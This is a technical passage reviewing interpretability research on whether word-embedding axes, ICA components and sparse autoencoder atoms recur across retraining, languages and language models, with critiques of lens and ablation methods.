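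Recovering the dictionary itself also requires sufficiently diverse codes, the other condition that *Position* (2025) discusses for SAEs. Suppose every word that uses a "beer" atom also uses a "drinks" atom. We can then add some of the "drinks" atom to the "beer" atom and reduce the weights on "drinks" to compensate. The rebuilt vectors stay the same and the codes are usually just as sparse, so we can't tell from the data which version is right. Many topics in language are parts of broader ones, so this problem is probably common.

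*When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* (2011) proves that a suitable set of codes exists for any dictionary that meets the spark condition. With m atoms and k non-zero weights per code, the set contains

N = k · (m choose k)²

codes, where (m choose k) is the number of ways to pick k atoms out of m. For three atoms and one non-zero weight, N is 9. For Arora and colleagues' 2,000 atoms and five weights, it is about 3.5 × 10²⁹, while a vocabulary has perhaps a few hundred thousand words. Fewer may be enough in practice, but this theorem doesn't guarantee it.

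Far fewer vectors are enough if the dictionary has no more atoms than the space has dimensions. Cohen and Gillis (2018), in *Identifiability of Complete Dictionary Learning*, show that for r atoms and k weights per vector, a number of vectors proportional to r³/(r − k)² is enough if they are well spread. For 300 atoms and five weights, this expression is about 310. So the extra atoms, which are the main advantage over a rotation, also make it much harder to guarantee that the dictionary is the right one.

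Real embeddings also contain noise, and no code rebuilds them exactly. *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* (2016) extends the theory to this case. If the spark condition holds and the codes are diverse enough, any other dictionary that fits the data about as well must be close to the original, apart from order and scale. This guarantee applies only if the data really come from a sparse code with a small error. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* cites a similar result, that SAEs which keep only the k largest entries of each code have unique features if the reconstruction error is zero. Trained SAEs normally leave some error, so one has to retrain them to find out whether they learn the same atoms again.

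## Do the same axes return after retraining, in another language or in another model?

One of Park and colleagues' rotated axes was about painting. Suppose someone retrains the vectors on the same text from new random starting values, rotates them the same way, and finds no such axis. Then the first axis came from one training run and is weak evidence about English. If the axis does return, it reflects something in the text. If it also returns in vectors for Japanese, it can't be a quirk of one collection of English articles.

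The readability of an axis doesn't establish whether it will return, since people can name an axis that appears in only one run and may be unable to name one that appears in every run.

### Two models of the same Russian text

Zobnin trained two fastText models on Russian Wikipedia with the same settings. FastText is a relative of word2vec that also learns from groups of letters inside words. Because training is partly random, the two embedding matrices M₁ and M₂ had different columns.

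His argument for why they should differ only by a rotation starts from the assumption that both models give nearly the same cosines between words. If all vectors have length 1, this means M₁M₁' ≈ M₂M₂'. The singular value decomposition factors each matrix into UΣV', where U has perpendicular columns of length 1, Σ is a diagonal matrix of singular values, and V is orthogonal. One can choose U and Σ from MM' alone, so the two models share them:

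M₁ ≈ UΣV₁' and M₂ ≈ UΣV₂', so M₂ ≈ M₁V₁V₂'

The product V₁V₂' is orthogonal, so the second model is approximately a rotated copy of the first. This conclusion depends mostly on the assumption about cosines. Word2vec's objective doesn't guarantee that the assumption holds, although two runs can differ less when they start from the same kind of small random numbers.

The same formula gives the two models a common set of axes, since M₁V₁ ≈ UΣ ≈ M₂V₂. Rotating each model by its own V gives its principal axes, ordered by how much of the vectors' squared length lies along each. These axes should agree between the models, apart from their signs.

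Zobnin compared the axes of two models by taking the 50 highest and 50 lowest words on each axis and pooling them, because an axis's sign is arbitrary. He paired the two axes, one from each model, that shared the most words, then repeated this with the remaining axes. The leading principal axes shared far more words across the models than the unrotated axes did, and nearly all of them had the same rank in both models. The later principal axes did not match reliably.

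The reason is that the later singular values are very close together. Suppose the squared singular values of two axes are 10 and 5, and retraining adds a small cross-term of 0.1 between them in W'W. The new principal axes are then turned by an angle θ with

tan 2θ = 2 · 0.1 / (10 − 5)

which makes θ about 1 degree. If the two values are 5.1 and 5.0, the same cross-term turns the axes by 32 degrees. The plane containing them hasn't moved, but their top words may be quite different.

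Even a stable axis may reflect the training text rather than the language. In published Russian models, Zobnin found leading axes for surnames, foreign words, fairy-tale characters and words from Wikipedia's discussion pages. The discussion-page axis might well return in every model trained on Wikipedia, but there is no reason to expect it in a model trained on novels.

### Matching ICA axes across seven languages

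ICA relies on the shape of each column's distribution instead of its variance, so it may determine axes that principal components leave undetermined. In *Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA*, Yamagiwa and colleagues tested this on fastText vectors trained on separate texts in English, Spanish, Russian, Arabic, Hindi, Chinese and Japanese. They kept 50,000 words per language and ran ICA on each language alone.

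To compare English axes with Spanish ones, they used 11,965 pairs of translated words. For each pair of axes, they correlated the English words' values on the English axis with their translations' values on the Spanish axis. With 300 axes per language, this gives 90,000 correlations. They matched the two axes with the highest correlation first and continued in descending order.

Among the 100 best-matched axes, English axes were clearly correlated with their Spanish partners, while most other pairs had correlations close to zero. The first five axes were about first names, ships and the sea, countries, plants, and meals. Principal components matched much less well under the same procedure.

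Picking the best of 90,000 correlations favours high values, but not by enough to explain this result. For unrelated axes, a correlation over 11,965 pairs is typically about 0.01 in size, and the largest of 90,000 would be around 0.04. This estimate is rough because a few extreme words can dominate an ICA axis. However, the weak result for principal components also suggests that the procedure doesn't produce good matches by itself.

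Matching finds a partner for nearly every axis, whether or not the two correspond well. When Yamagiwa and colleagues matched the axes of five image models, 292 principal components had a partner in every model, compared with 276 ICA axes, although the ICA axes corresponded better. Only the strength of the correlations is therefore evidence that the same axes return, and the number of matched axes means little.

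They also compared fastText with BERT, a language model that gives a word a different vector in each sentence. The axis for ships and the sea appeared in both. On BERT's version, two uses of "shore" to mean land beside the sea had high values, while its use in "shore up" had a value near zero. In the image models, one axis had high values for pictures of bottles and beer, and the matching fastText axis had high values for "beer", "bottle" and "wine".

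The axes are more distinct in some languages than in others. The median kurtosis was about 15 for Chinese, less than half the value for English. Yamagiwa and colleagues leave open whether the difference comes from the languages or from how the vectors were trained.

### What the translation scores measure

If the axes were the same in every language, one could translate a word by finding the foreign word with the same coordinates. Yamagiwa and colleagues tried this by translating 1,500 English words into Spanish, French, German, Italian and Russian. A translation counted as correct if the nearest of 50,000 foreign words was in the dictionary entry, so guessing would almost never succeed.

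They compared four methods. Least squares finds the matrix that best maps the English vectors onto their translations in a set of training pairs. Orthogonal mapping does the same but allows only rotations and reflections. The other two transform each language separately, one with ICA and the other with whitened PCA, and then only reorder the axes. These two also need a dictionary, because they use the training pairs to reorder the axes.

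Each method was run on two collections of fastText vectors, before and after multiplying each language's vectors by its own random matrix. These are the average accuracies in percent:

| Method | 157-language vectors | The same, distorted | MUSE vectors | The same, distorted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 84.72 | 55.28 | 78.91 | 51.44 |
| Orthogonal mapping | 84.95 | 18.72 | 78.41 | 20.19 |
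| ICA | 19.48 | 18.60 | 43.27 | 43.31 |
| Principal components | 0.92 | 0.64 | 2.13 | 0.40 |

Orthogonal mapping's 84.95% shows that the undistorted clouds of word vectors have nearly the same shape in these languages, so a rotation is enough to align them. ICA's 19.48% shows that its axes capture only part of this agreement. ICA scored 27% for Spanish and 11% for Russian. Arabic, Hindi, Chinese and Japanese were not tested on translation.

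Random stretching ruins the orthogonal method because a rotation can't change angles. Suppose the English vectors for italy (3, 3) and minister (3, −3), which are at right angles, have identical Spanish counterparts. Tripling the first column of the Spanish vectors turns them into (9, 3) and (9, −3), whose cosine is 0.8, and no rotation of the English vectors can reproduce that. Least squares can cancel the distortion of the English vectors, but the Spanish ones stay distorted, and the search for the nearest word uses their cosines. This is probably why least squares also lost about 30 points.

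Yamagiwa and colleagues created the distortion by multiplying a random diagonal matrix on both sides by square matrices of normally distributed random numbers. They describe these square matrices as roughly orthogonal, but at this size such a matrix stretches some directions almost twofold and shrinks others nearly to zero, so it distorts angles severely even without the diagonal matrix.

Distorting the vectors with an invertible linear map should not affect ICA. Whitening cancels all of the map except a rotation, and ICA searches through all rotations anyway, so it should find the same axes again. Its stable scores confirm that the program works as intended, but they add no evidence that languages share axes. The paper's conclusion that ICA "performed comparably to the supervised baselines" holds only against orthogonal mapping on distorted vectors, and even on those vectors least squares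 did far better on the 157-language collection.

The same invariance casts doubt on the paper's explanation that ICA scored higher on the MUSE vectors because their publishers had already aligned the languages. If the alignment was an invertible linear map, it would not have affected ICA's result. Random distortion should also have removed any benefit from the alignment, yet the score stayed at 43%. The higher score seems more likely to come from a difference in the underlying vectors, such as the text they were trained on.

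The axes can be called "universal" in the sense that many topics, such as ships or plants, have a recognisable axis in each language. The coordinate systems are still not interchangeable, since four out of five translations from the 157-language vectors were wrong. A few hundred related words are enough to give two axes a clear correlation, but translation depends on the small differences between words across all 300 axes.

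### The native axes of language models

Yamagiwa and colleagues had to search for axes that recur. A model's native basis, the coordinates in which it was trained, could also recur, and no search would be needed to find it. There is no reason to expect this in word2vec, but in larger models the Adam optimiser might favour certain axes.

De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, ran 627 sentences through 12 language models from six families, with 124 million to 3 billion parameters. They used some of the sentences to match each coordinate of one model's residual stream to the most strongly correlated coordinate of another model, then measured the correlation on held-out sentences. They repeated the procedure after randomly rotating one model's coordinates. Rotation preserves all distances, so a lower correlation afterwards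 must come from the choice of axes.

With Pythia-160M as the reference model, the average correlation was 0.27 for the native axes and 0.25 after a random rotation. The difference was small but had the same sign in all 12 comparisons. Most of the 0.27 is not evidence of shared axes, since randomly rotated axes also correlate well above zero. They do so because each coordinate is paired with its best match among hundreds of candidates, and because the models represent similar content.

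One of the 12 comparisons was between two Pythia-160M models that differed only in random seed. Their native axes had an average correlation of 0.30, and random rotation lowered this by about as much as it did for other pairs. If retraining produced the same axes, the correlation would be close to 1.

De Varda and colleagues also found that the native axes correlated more strongly than rotated ones with brain scans of people reading the same sentences. After rotation, the average correlation fell from 0.065 to 0.054 in one experiment and from 0.071 to 0.052 in the other. These values are low partly because the scans are noisy. Even in the most reliable spots in the brain's language areas, the average correlation between responses to the same sentences in different sessions was only about 0.1.

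For linguistic features, such as whether a sentence is grammatical or how pleasant a word is, the native axes had an advantage of 0.018 to 0.054. A linear predictor of these features also concentrated its weights on fewer native axes than rotated ones.

De Varda and colleagues then searched for the rotation that best matched each target, and it matched better than the native axes for every model and target. When they used all recorded spots in the language areas, the correlations in the first brain experiment were 0.037 for random axes, 0.044 for native axes and 0.057 for the best rotation. The native axes' gain over random axes was thus about a third of the best rotation's gain, which is what De Varda and colleagues mean by "partially canonical".

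A single rotation worked about as well for all the linguistic features together as separate rotations did for each. This does not show that there is one correct coordinate system, because the features amount to only 23 labels or rating scales, and even the smallest GPT-2 has 768 coordinates. One rotation could give each label or scale a good axis and leave the remaining axes pointing anywhere.

The native axes gain most of their advantage during training. Across five sizes of Pythia, the average gap between native and rotated axes grew from 0.003, which could be chance, at the start of training to 0.014 at the end. De Varda and colleagues name the Adam optimizer as a possible cause but did not train models without it.

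The averages exclude the embedding layer. The results therefore concern the vectors inside the network after it has processed a sentence, and provide no evidence that the columns of a model's embedding matrix have preferred axes.

### Training the same dictionary twice

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) have more freedom than a rotation, so their dictionaries could vary even more between runs. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) measured how much a dictionary depends on its random starting values. They trained two SAEs, each with 32,768 atoms, on one layer of Pythia-160M, using the same data in the same order.

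Each atom has one vector in the encoder and one in the decoder. An algorithm paired the atoms of the two SAEs one to one to maximize the average cosine, once for the encoder vectors and once for the decoder vectors. An atom counted as shared if it got the same partner both times, with a cosine of at least 0.7. Only 42% of the atoms were shared, even though this threshold is lenient and allows an angle of about 45 degrees. In a dictionary with 131,000 atoms on Llama 3 8B, 30% were shared.

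Comparing more runs reduced the share of unmatched atoms only slowly. With nine SAEs, about 35% of the atoms in a typical one still had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

Some of these unmatched atoms were easy to interpret, so a clear description does not guarantee that an atom will return. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 out of 1 in a test of how well the description identified the texts that activated the atom. Its assigned partner in the other SAE was active on single characters inside longer words.

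Earlier work reported more stable results. An appendix to *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reports that training was robust across two seeds, and Paulo and Belrose cite earlier results in which over 90% of atoms recurred in SAEs for GPT-2. They point out that those dictionaries were smaller and used an L1 penalty. The SAEs in their own main experiments instead keep a fixed number of the largest weights. In their tests, the L1 penalty and longer training increased the overlap, while larger dictionaries and more active atoms reduced it.

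### Dictionaries of different sizes

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether large dictionaries just add detail to small ones, which may be more stable. They compared eight SAEs for GPT-2 with 768 to 98,304 atoms. They inserted single atoms from a larger SAE into a smaller one and checked whether the smaller SAE then rebuilt the model's vectors more accurately.

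Atoms from the larger dictionary with a cosine below 0.7 to every atom in the smaller one usually improved the smaller dictionary when added to it, so they contained information it lacked. Of the 1,536 atoms in the second-smallest SAE, 657 had no close counterpart in the smallest, including one for the phrase "make sure".

The other atoms mostly made the result worse because they duplicated something already there. Some resembled several atoms of the smaller SAE at once, which suggests that large dictionaries also combine simple ideas into compound ones. Penalising non-sparse codes encourages these combinations. With perpendicular atoms for "blue" and "square", representing a blue square takes two weights of 1, giving an L1 penalty of 2. A single "blue square" atom needs one weight of 1.41, which lowers the penalty to 1.41. With three colours and three shapes, nine compound atoms give sparser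 codes than six simple ones, though they express nothing new.

Leask and colleagues tested this by training a second SAE, with only 2,304 atoms, on the 49,152 atoms of a larger one. It split the atom for Albert Einstein into science, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of such parts, GPT-4o mini picked the right original atom out of five 73% of the time. But the second SAE explained only 55% of the variance, so many atoms may be less divisible than the one for Einstein.

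### Stable regions with unstable axes

An atom that does not return after retraining may have been noise, or the new dictionary may have divided the same region differently. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs, each with 16,384 atoms, on one layer of GPT-2 to distinguish these cases. For each atom in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs contained an atom with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it.

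On average, an atom returned in about 75% of runs, but few atoms were near that average. Most returned in almost every run, and a smaller group returned in almost none. The 75% isn't directly comparable with Paulo and Belrose's 42%, because the model was different, the dictionary was half as large, and the criterion for counting an atom as returned ignored the encoder vectors.

Removing the unstable atoms damaged the rebuilt vectors and GPT-2's predictions less than removing a quarter as many stable atoms. The unstable atoms were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for the stable ones. Substrings were mentioned in 39% of the unstable atoms' descriptions and 11% of the stable atoms' descriptions.

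Together, though, the unstable atoms occupied much the same part of the space in every run. Gerasimov and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise unstable atoms from their direction in one SAE, and it worked almost as well on another. The main directions spanned by the unstable atoms also matched closely between runs. This resembles Zobnin's later principal axes, where retraining preserves a plane but rotates the axes within it. The months of the year are another example, since they lie on a circle that a dictionary could divide into atoms at many different points.

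However, the region is large. The unstable atoms filled 59% to 65% of the space by a measure of effective dimension, compared with about 80% for the stable ones. A random subspace with 60% of the dimensions would contain about 60% of an unrelated vector's squared length, so only overlap beyond that is evidence of a shared region.

Gerasimov and colleagues also built a more reproducible dictionary. They pooled the atoms of several SAEs, removed near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 that recurred most often, and briefly trained this dictionary. It reconstructed GPT-2's vectors about as well as an ordinary SAE. But when they trained such a dictionary further, some of its atoms moved towards directions that recur less often, which suggests that these directions also help to reconstruct the vectors.

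## How much of a language model can an embedding matrix or a dictionary explain?

A dictionary would describe the vectors at only one point in a network, even if every training run produced the same dictionary. Madsen and colleagues similarly regret that most methods for explaining a whole model through its vocabulary use the embedding matrix, because it "only provides a limited picture". They suggest also using other information, such as each word's total contribution to the model's predictions across many texts.

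The objection hardly affects the simplest uses of word vectors. If a program averages the word vectors of a film review and applies a linear classifier, the embedding matrix and one weight per column make up the whole system. In a language model, the matrix is only the first step. GPT-2 Small's embedding matrix, with 50,257 rows and 768 columns, holds about 31% of the model's 124 million parameters. Nearly all the others are in the layers that follow.

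Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of methods for studying the inside of language models, describe these steps. The model looks up the row for token t and, in older designs such as GPT-2, adds a vector p for the token's position:

x = W[t] + p

This is the first state of the residual stream. Each layer then adds two more vectors to it:

x_mid = x + attention(x)

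x_next = x_mid + feedforward(x_mid)

The attention block brings in information from earlier tokens, and the feed-forward block processes each token separately.

The embedding matrix has one vector per token, the same in every sentence, and it does not specify what the layers compute from that vector. The model may also barely use a readable axis. For example, if every matrix that reads from the residual stream gave zero weight to one direction, people could still name that direction from its top words, but changing it would hardly affect the output.

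### Four occurrences of "bank"

Liu and Han (2026), in *ICA Lens*, demonstrate the effect of context with a short story in which the word "bank" occurs four times. Maya stops at the bank to deposit a check, and later sits on the grassy bank of a river. She then reflects that she has seen "first a bank" with counters and vaults, "then a bank" of earth. Liu and Han applied independent component analysis (ICA) to GPT-2 Small's embedding matrix and, separately, to its residual stream after each layer. At each "bank" they listed the five components with the largest absolute values. These are some of them, under the names that annotators gave them:

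| Layer | "stopped at the bank" | "on the grassy bank" | "first a bank" | "then a bank" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | bank/mortgage, room or place, letter B | the same | the same | the same |
| 6 | financial, place, dollar/euro | building/place, financial, letter B | follows "a", financial, building/place | repetition, follows "a", financial |
| 10 | department, investment, $ | crouch/sit, body movement, area/field | department, investment, area/field | area/field, department, investment |

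The embedding gives all four the same list. The position vectors differ, but they carry no information about money or rivers. By layer 10, the grassy bank has components for posture and outdoor space, and the first bank has components for finance.

The fourth "bank" also means a riverbank, but its components are partly financial. GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so the components at this token can reflect "counters, accounts, and vaults, then a bank" but not "of earth holding the river in place", which comes later. They may therefore differ from the meaning a reader gets from the whole sentence.

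Each layer has its own ICA axes, so "financial" in layer 6 and "financial" in layer 8 are different axes that annotators gave the same name. The story is also a single hand-written example. When Liu and Han repeated it with two larger models, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B Base, the lists were less readable. In Gemma's layer 9, for instance, several of the strongest components at "first a bank" had no name.

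The embedding components are still informative about words in isolation. In Qwen's embedding matrix, "king" and "queen" share a strong component for royalty. "Queen" also has strong components for women and for the letter Q, while "king" has one for the letter K but none for men among its top five. Likewise, "actress" has a strong component for women, but the strongest components of "actor" are for acting and film. The usual analogy king − man + woman = queen does not show this asymmetry because it treats gender as a single step between two otherwise similar words.

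### Making ICA converge

An earlier comparison of ICA with sparse autoencoders (SAEs) used a standard FastICA program. Liu and Han argue that such programs often fail on language models because a few tokens have extremely long vectors, which dominate the calculation. A few components also keep oscillating, and the usual stopping rule rejects the whole layer unless every component has settled.

They made three changes. They scaled every vector to length 1 before whitening. They accepted a layer if at least 95% of its components had settled by the time limit, and marked the rest as unstable. If fewer had settled, they halved the number of components and tried again, down to a minimum of 16.

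They took a million tokens from a public text collection and fitted ICA to the vectors of each layer. For GPT-2, 2 of 12 layers met the standard rule with the original vectors, and 8 did with the scaled ones. Accepting layers in which 95% of the components had settled raised this to 10, and the total number of rounds fell from 3,492 to 2,741.

Convergence only means that the search has settled. With only 1,000 tokens, 9 layers met the standard rule after scaling, one more than with a million. But 1,000 points in 768 dimensions are so few that ICA can find axes that depend on a handful of tokens. Scaling also discards the vectors' lengths, which may contain information.

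In all three models, values on ICA axes had much higher kurtosis than those on random axes, as expected from ICA's objective. More interestingly, the atoms of published SAEs also had higher kurtosis than random directions, although SAE training does not aim for this. The CLIP experiment ran the same search on scrambled vectors, but Liu and Han did not, so it is unclear how much of ICA's kurtosis a search would find in noise. With a million tokens, it is probably a small part.

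### Labels for 150 components

Liu and Han drew 50 settled components at random from each model and had expert annotators name whichever end of each component had the strongest example. The annotators looked at the top examples and, in unclear cases, at examples from the middle of the range and the opposite end. They then wrote sentences that should or should not activate the component, and revised the name until it fitted.

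| Model | High confidence | Medium | Low | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 44 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 43 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B Base | 40 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Total | 127 | 8 | 7 | 8 |

One component in GPT-2, for example, seemed to respond to video games. Its value was 21.5 in a sentence that began "Don't fight before dragon unless our jungler has Smite up" and 0.2 in a similar sentence about not leaving before dinner.

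A second expert then checked the 127 high-confidence names with new test sentences. The expert found support for 121 and partial support for the other six, and gave 112 a score of at least 8 out of 10. However, the expert knew each original name before writing the sentences, and some of the suggested corrections were substantial. For example, "Scientific research, Citation" became "scientific reference-title final period", which describes a punctuation mark in a particular place rather than a topic.

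The annotators did not apply the same naming procedure to principal components, SAE atoms or random directions. Without this comparison, it is unclear how much of the 127 out of 150 is due to ICA and how much to the annotators' freedom to revise a name until it worked. Only five of the 150 components came from an embedding matrix (four of these received high-confidence names), so the result is mostly about hidden layers.

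Many of the hidden components nevertheless depend on the token alone. For each component, Liu and Han took examples where it was strong and measured how much preceding text the model needed for the component to rank among the 15 strongest again. They tried up to 11 tokens, including the target token. According to their list of components, the target token was enough for 28 of the 79 high-confidence components from the hidden layers of Gemma and Qwen. These include components for "get", "without" and the letter X, some of them from late layers. An embedding matrix may therefore explain more of the later vectors than the bank example suggests.

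Other components needed much more text. One in Gemma, for example, responds when a sentence refers back to one of two alternatives. Components that needed more context tended to have lower kurtosis, with rank correlations between −0.41 and −0.50. A search for high kurtosis may therefore favour components that respond to single words or short phrases, which are also the easiest to name.

### How ICA compares with principal components and SAEs

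Liu and Han used sparse probing, a test from the SAEBench collection, to check whether a few components contain enough information to recognise a topic. If the topic is world news, the test averages each component over all the tokens of each article, picks the k components whose averages best separate world news from other articles, and trains a linear classifier on those k averages.

ICA did better than principal components in all three models and about as well as published SAEs. It also beat ITDA (which builds a dictionary with less compute) and small SAEs for one layer of Gemma. In word vectors, too, a few ICA components retained more information than a few principal components.

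In a second test, targeted probe perturbation, the program trains one classifier per topic on the model's vectors. It then sets the N components most associated with one topic to zero, rebuilds the vectors and runs the classifiers again. Ideally, the classifier for that topic gets much worse and the others stay the same. ICA did better than the SAEs when N was small or medium. With larger N the SAEs caught up and sometimes did better, partly because N components are a much larger share of ICA's total than of an SAE's.

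*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) advises against using this second test, targeted probe perturbation, to evaluate SAEs. Chanin repeated tests with different random seeds, ran them on artificial SAEs of known quality, and checked whether their scores distinguished different stages of training. Targeted probe perturbation failed several of these checks at its standard settings. A version of sparse probing was the most reliable test, but even it distinguished poorly between variants of the same SAE design. Liu and Han cite this audit and warn against relying on the perturbation test alone. ICA's lead over principal components in sparse probing is therefore better supported than its lead over SAEs in the perturbation test.

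Liu and Han present ICA as a first look that takes little compute and doesn't replace SAEs. ICA can return at most as many components as the layer has dimensions. Liu and Han also analysed only the residual stream after each layer, not what the attention and feed-forward blocks add to it. All three models are far smaller than the leading models of 2026, so we can't tell from these results whether the same remedies would work on the larger models.

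### What SAEs on hidden layers add

Researchers can train an SAE on almost any vector inside a model, including the outputs of the attention and feed-forward blocks. According to Zhang and colleagues, an SAE typically has 16 to 128 times as many atoms as the vector has dimensions. For GPT-2 Small, that would be 12,288 to 98,304 atoms, compared with ICA's 768 axes. Because the SAE's input comes from a hidden layer, its atoms can also respond to context.

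The main drawback is the amount of computation required, because each layer needs its own SAE. Liu and Han cite Gemma Scope, a published collection of hundreds of SAEs. Training each one took 4 to 16 billion tokens, and the whole project used more than 20% of the computing power that training GPT-3 took.

No atom represents the part of a vector that an SAE fails to reconstruct, so that part gets no name. Zhang and colleagues warn that if the rebuilt vectors replace the originals inside the model, small errors can accumulate and change the model's behavior. Some atoms are also wasted because they never become active during training.

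One can look for features missing from a dictionary by comparing its atoms with axes that another method found. For each ICA component, Liu and Han searched for the SAE atom with the most similar direction. Most components had a moderately similar atom, but some had none. The closest atom to a GPT-2 component for "water" had a cosine of 0.10 with it and was inactive on the component's strongest example. The best match among 30,000 random directions in 768 dimensions would have a cosine of about 0.15, so this match is no better than chance. The dictionary may still represent the feature as a sum of several atoms.

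SAE atoms get their names mostly from the texts that activate them most, as word2vec dimensions do from their top words. On Neuronpedia, a website for browsing SAEs, one Gemma atom had the label "positive affirmations and encouragement". Liu and Han found that its value was 99.5 for "She's passionate about books, travel, beauty, and all things cheese", 77.0 for the same sentence about a man, and 40.75 for a man who likes cars, football and video games. All three sentences are equally positive, so encouragement can't explain the differences. Liu and Han propose "female-centered narrative", which fits better, but the atom also seems to respond to the interests, since the two sentences about men have different values.

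Some ICA components may also stay active over more of a text than SAE atoms do. In a sentence about a visit to the bank, SAE atoms mostly peaked at one word, while some ICA components stayed active across "bank", "deposit", "check", "withdraw" and "cash". If we named such a component from a single highlighted word, we would overlook its activity on the others.

### Names from the output vocabulary

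There is a way to name a hidden direction without looking at any texts. At the end of a language model, the output matrix W_U converts the last hidden vector into one score per token, and a function called softmax turns these scores into probabilities. The logit lens, which a blogger called nostalgebraist proposed in 2020, applies the same matrix to a vector z from an earlier point in the model:

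p = softmax(zW_U)

If the most probable tokens are "Food" and "food", one might say z stands for food. Researchers interpret hidden states, the outputs of single neurons and SAE atoms this way. In GPT-2, W_U is the transpose of the embedding matrix, so naming a hidden direction with the lens means comparing it with the word embeddings.

This method can't distinguish good axes from bad ones, because W_U can compensate for any rotation of the hidden vector, just as a network's first layer can compensate for a rotation of its word vectors. Even a random direction gets a list of tokens, so someone still has to check whether the list is coherent, as with top words.

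It also assumes that a direction means the same thing in a middle layer as at the end. Suppose the output vectors are (0, 1) for "france" and (1, 0) for "chairman", and a middle layer contains the vector (1, 0). The lens returns "chairman". But if the later layers add (−1, 1), the final vector is (0, 1) and the model predicts "france". The lens correctly computes what the model would predict if it stopped at the middle layer, but the model uses that vector as input to later layers, which can change the prediction.

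*Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) describes the failure of the logit lens at middle layers as well documented. The tuned lens, a later method, is based on the idea that this failure comes from a rotation of the vectors between layers. According to *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025), the tuned lens learns a matrix and an offset for each layer that convert its vectors into a form the output matrix can decode. *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (2026) distinguishes this approach from lenses that use a learned map from the hidden vector directly to the vocabulary, without needing the model's output matrix.

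Another problem with a learned map is that it may find information the model never uses. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) tries to limit this by allowing its version of the tuned lens only to rescale and shift each coordinate. The paper studies function vectors, which researchers add to the residual stream to make a model perform a task, and concludes that these vectors can steer a model even when the lens can't decode them. But rescaling and shifting coordinates can't undo a rotation, so this check doesn't rule out that the vectors are decodable in a rotated basis.

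Zhang and colleagues classify evidence from the vocabulary as correlational, but they sometimes draw stronger conclusions from it. They cite a 2024 experiment in which the middle layers of a multilingual model decoded to English words, and conclude that English is the model's internal pivot for reasoning. The experiment shows that the middle-layer vectors lie close to the output vectors of English words, but not that the model needs English to reach its answer.

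Some recent methods therefore include the later layers. *Reader--Writer Coupling in Transformer MLPs* (2026) names the outputs of feed-forward units from their 16 highest- and lowest-scoring tokens, then compares these names with the effect of removing the unit. The comparison is necessary because later layers can cancel what a unit adds. According to the summary in *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026), the Jacobian lens from Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* measures a hidden vector's average effect on later outputs across many contexts. This method does not assume a shared basis, but averaging can hide a direction that has opposite effects in different contexts.

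*Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) takes the opposite approach and ignores hidden states. It computes the principal directions of the output matrix without running the model on any text. This is fast, but like analysis of the input embedding, it can only show how the vocabulary is arranged, not how the model predicts a word.

### Changing an axis to see whether it matters

One can change the value on an axis while the model is running and watch the output. For a hidden vector h (a row) and an axis q (a column of length 1), the value is hq. Replacing it with a new value c gives

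h_new = h + (c − hq)q'

All directions perpendicular to q stay the same. Setting c to 0 or the average value removes the axis's information, which is called ablation. Taking c from a run of the model on a different text is called patching.

This formula needs adjusting for ICA and SAEs, because their axes are generally not at right angles. In the earlier example of an oblique rotation, job titles lay along (1, 0) and countries along (0.71, 0.71). A vector (x, y) then has a job-title value of x − y and a country value of 1.41y. Adding (0.71, 0.71) raises the country value by 1 without changing the job-title value. But adding (0, 1.41), the weights that compute the country value, also lowers the job-title value by 1.41. Liu and Han therefore keep two sets of directions, one to compute the components' values and one to change them.

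In causal tracing, a 2022 patching experiment that Zhang and colleagues describe, a model reads a sentence about the Space Needle and predicts "Seattle". The researchers add noise to the embeddings of "Space Needle" until the prediction fails, then restore one hidden vector at a time from the original run. If restoring a vector brings "Seattle" back, that vector carried the relevant information. Restoring a single axis in the same way would show whether that axis alone is enough to recover the prediction.

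In the story about Maya, one could take the value of the "financial" component at "grassy bank" and insert it at "stopped at the bank". If the axis matters, words like "deposit" should become less likely to come next, while unrelated predictions should stay the same. The same change along a control axis with similar variance should have less effect. Without this control, the test might only show that disturbing the model makes it worse. Patching a value this way can also produce combinations of values that never occur in normal use, so even a clear effect may not reflect how the model usually works.

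The perturbation test in *ICA Lens* doesn't meet this standard. It changes the vectors as ablation does, but measures the effect on classifiers that the researchers trained, not on the text that the model produces. A classifier can rely on information that the model doesn't use. The test therefore shows that ICA separates information about topics, but not that the model depends on the components.

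An older experiment has a similar limitation. In *Incremental Sense Weight Training for the Interpretation of Contextualized Word Embeddings*, Jiang, Yang and Choi (2019) worked with BERT and two other models that give a word a different vector in each sentence. For each word sense, they learned which dimensions contributed least to the similarity between its occurrences and set the lowest 5% to zero. Then they identified the senses of new occurrences from their nearest neighbours. The score for BERT with its last four layers combined fell from 67.3 to 64.5, while the scores for some single layers of the models rose. Because they deleted the dimensions after the model had finished, the experiment shows which ones a nearest-neighbour search needs but can't show which ones BERT itself uses.

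Some experiments from 2025 and 2026 measured how removing axes or atoms changed a model's output. Removing axes related to photo backgrounds made CLIP better at recognising birds, and removing stable SAE atoms damaged GPT-2's predictions more than removing unstable ones. These results show that some axes and atoms affect the output, but the CLIP experiment did not include a comparison with unrotated axes, and the GPT-2 experiment removed atoms in groups and did not test whether their names were accurate.

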